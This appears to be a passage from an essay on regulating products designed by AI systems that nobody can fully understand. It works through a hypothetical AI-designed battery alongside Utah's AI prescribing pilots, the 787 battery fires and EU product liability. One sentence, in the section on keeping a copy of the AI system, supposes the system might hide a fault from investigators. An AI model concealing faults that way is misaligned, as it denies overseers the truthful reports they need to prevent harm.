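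Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. They review the AI's decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, then check a weekly sample.

If none of the first 500 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as one in 167, the 95% upper limit given by the rule of three. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has only about a 39% chance of appearing among those 500. Suppose the system later treats 400 new patients a week and doctors check 20 of them. A mistake that occurs once in 1,000 patients would happen every two or three weeks, but the doctors would see one only about once a year. They would have to rely on patients to report the others.

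The trial also depends on doctors who can recognise a bad prescription because they know the disease and the drugs. Only the prescriber is new. But inspectors approving the first 100 batteries could only watch what the cells did, because no inspector can look at a cell and see that the fourth layer is wrong.

People may also disagree about who should decide when a trial is safe enough to continue. In January 2026 Utah let Doctronic's system renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. Doctors were to review the first 250 patients immediately and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability". In April the state's medical licensing board urged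 officials to suspend the trial (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, 2026). They declined, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the trial was a controlled test and that the company had to show it was safe before the second phase.

A staged start works best if any harm stays with the first users, appears before the next stage begins, and stops when somebody withdraws the product. Acne creams come close to meeting these conditions, but permanent changes to patients' genes don't, because doctors can stop treating new patients but can't reverse the change in those already treated.

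The risk with the battery is harm that takes years to appear, but the manufacturer could use its staged sale as an early warning. The first 1,000 cells, in remote sheds, would always be three years older than the million sold in the fourth year. If one cell in 1,000 burns in its tenth winter, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the shed cells will burn, which would give the manufacturer three years to recall the million before their own tenth winter. This works only if the shed cells get the same use and weather as the customers' cells.

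A limited first release of an organism that spreads by itself can become a full release. Biologists have designed genes called gene drives, which copy themselves so that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit them, instead of the usual half. If a drive starts as 1% of the copies of a gene in a mosquito population, copies itself perfectly and does the insects no harm, the share of ordinary copies starts at 0.99 and is squared in each generation. After eight generations it is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 0.08, so the drive makes up 92% of the copies. A smaller release would only delay this by a few generations.

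Australian scientists lost control of a trial like this in 1995. They were testing a rabbit-killing virus in pens on Wardang Island, off South Australia, when it escaped, probably on flying insects. It reached the mainland before the government had decided whether to release it, and killed millions of rabbits within months. Many farmers were pleased, but nobody could have stopped the virus if it had also killed other animals.

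### Finding the fault

In January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a parked Boeing 787 in Boston. Nine days later, another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after its battery failed, and regulators grounded the fleet. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 when these two failed.

Investigators found that a cell had short-circuited and overheated its neighbours, but neither the American nor the Japanese team could establish for certain what caused the short circuit. Boeing's engineers listed about 80 possible causes and changed the design to deal with them. They also put the battery in a steel box that vented smoke outside the aircraft. The US regulator let the 787 fly again in April 2013, well before the investigations ended. When a cell in another 787 failed the following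 January, the box contained the damage.

A regulator can approve a repair without knowing the exact cause of a failure if the repair contains the worst result. But Boeing's engineers could list 80 possible causes because they knew how lithium-ion cells work. Engineers who didn't understand the new battery could still build a strong box around it, but they wouldn't know what else to change.

### Changing the recipe

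A factory can't make a product in exactly the same way forever, because suppliers close and machines wear out. The US government struggled to resume production of Fogbank, a secret material in nuclear warheads, after a gap of more than ten years. Few records remained, and most of the experienced staff had left. The first new batches were not good enough, even though the engineers thought they were following the old process. They eventually found that Fogbank depended on an impurity in one of the original ingredients, and that the modern process removed it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered.

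The battery manufacturer could ask its AI system which changes were safe, but only while the system was still running. Patients have already suffered from a similar dependence on a company. More than 350 people had received the Argus II, an implant that gives some blind people limited sight, when its maker, Second Sight, stopped supporting it around 2020. Patients who broke a part could no longer count on getting another. Engineers understood the implant, so another company could in principle have made the parts, but a newer AI system might not be able to follow the theory behind the battery, or might replace that theory with a different one.

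An authority could require the manufacturer to leave a working copy of the AI system with a third party, as some software customers already require suppliers to do with their code. Investigators could then question the system after an accident. But if the system had hidden the fault before the accident, it might continue to hide it.

### Who pays

In the European Union, a person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But in most member states the manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it sold the product. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that this means the most advanced accessible knowledge, not just what the industry usually knows. The court's adviser, Giuseppe Tesauro, said that a European manufacturer could hardly have known about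 research published in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria.

The battery would be a stranger case, because the manufacturer owned the derivation but could not follow it. Somewhere in its tens of thousands of pages, the derivation might imply that a crushed cell gives off poison. The manufacturer could say it had no way to find this by reading. An injured rescuer could reply that it should at least have asked the AI system about crushing, which would have cost almost nothing. The rescuer's argument seems better, because otherwise manufacturers would benefit from understanding as little as possible.

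A new EU directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, keeps this defence but makes cases easier to bring. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove, a court can presume the defect once the injured person shows that one is likely. The manufacturer might then try to recover the money from the company behind the AI system, but it would have to show that the design was at fault and not its own factory. That would be difficult without an explanation of how the design works.

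### A checklist for the battery

Suppose the manufacturer applies to sell the battery for storing solar power at home. An authority could demand a great deal without asking how it works:

| What the authority could demand | What it would still not know |
|---|---|
| A second factory builds working cells from the instructions, with powders from other suppliers | Which steps and impurities matter |
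| An independent laboratory measures the energy in randomly chosen cells | How much they will hold after ten winters |
| Testers crush, pierce, soak and overheat cells in random combinations and analyse the gases | What other treatments might do |
| A casing contains the worst fire that testers can start | Whether something harmful could leak out slowly |
| Cells age in sheds for several years ahead of the customers' cells | Whether customers' homes differ from the sheds in a way that matters |
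| The manufacturer repeats the tests after every change of supplier or process | Whether a change weakened something the tests miss |
| Each battery records its temperature and use, and the manufacturer keeps samples and a copy of the AI system | Whether anyone could use these to explain a failure |
| The manufacturer has a recall plan and insurance | How large the losses could be |

An authority could reasonably accept this evidence for batteries in detached sheds, where a fire would do limited damage and the owner could disconnect the cells. The case for allowing them in bedrooms or aircraft would be much weaker. The authority could reconsider allowing them in homes after the oldest cells had been through ten winters, but only for cells that the factory still made the same way.
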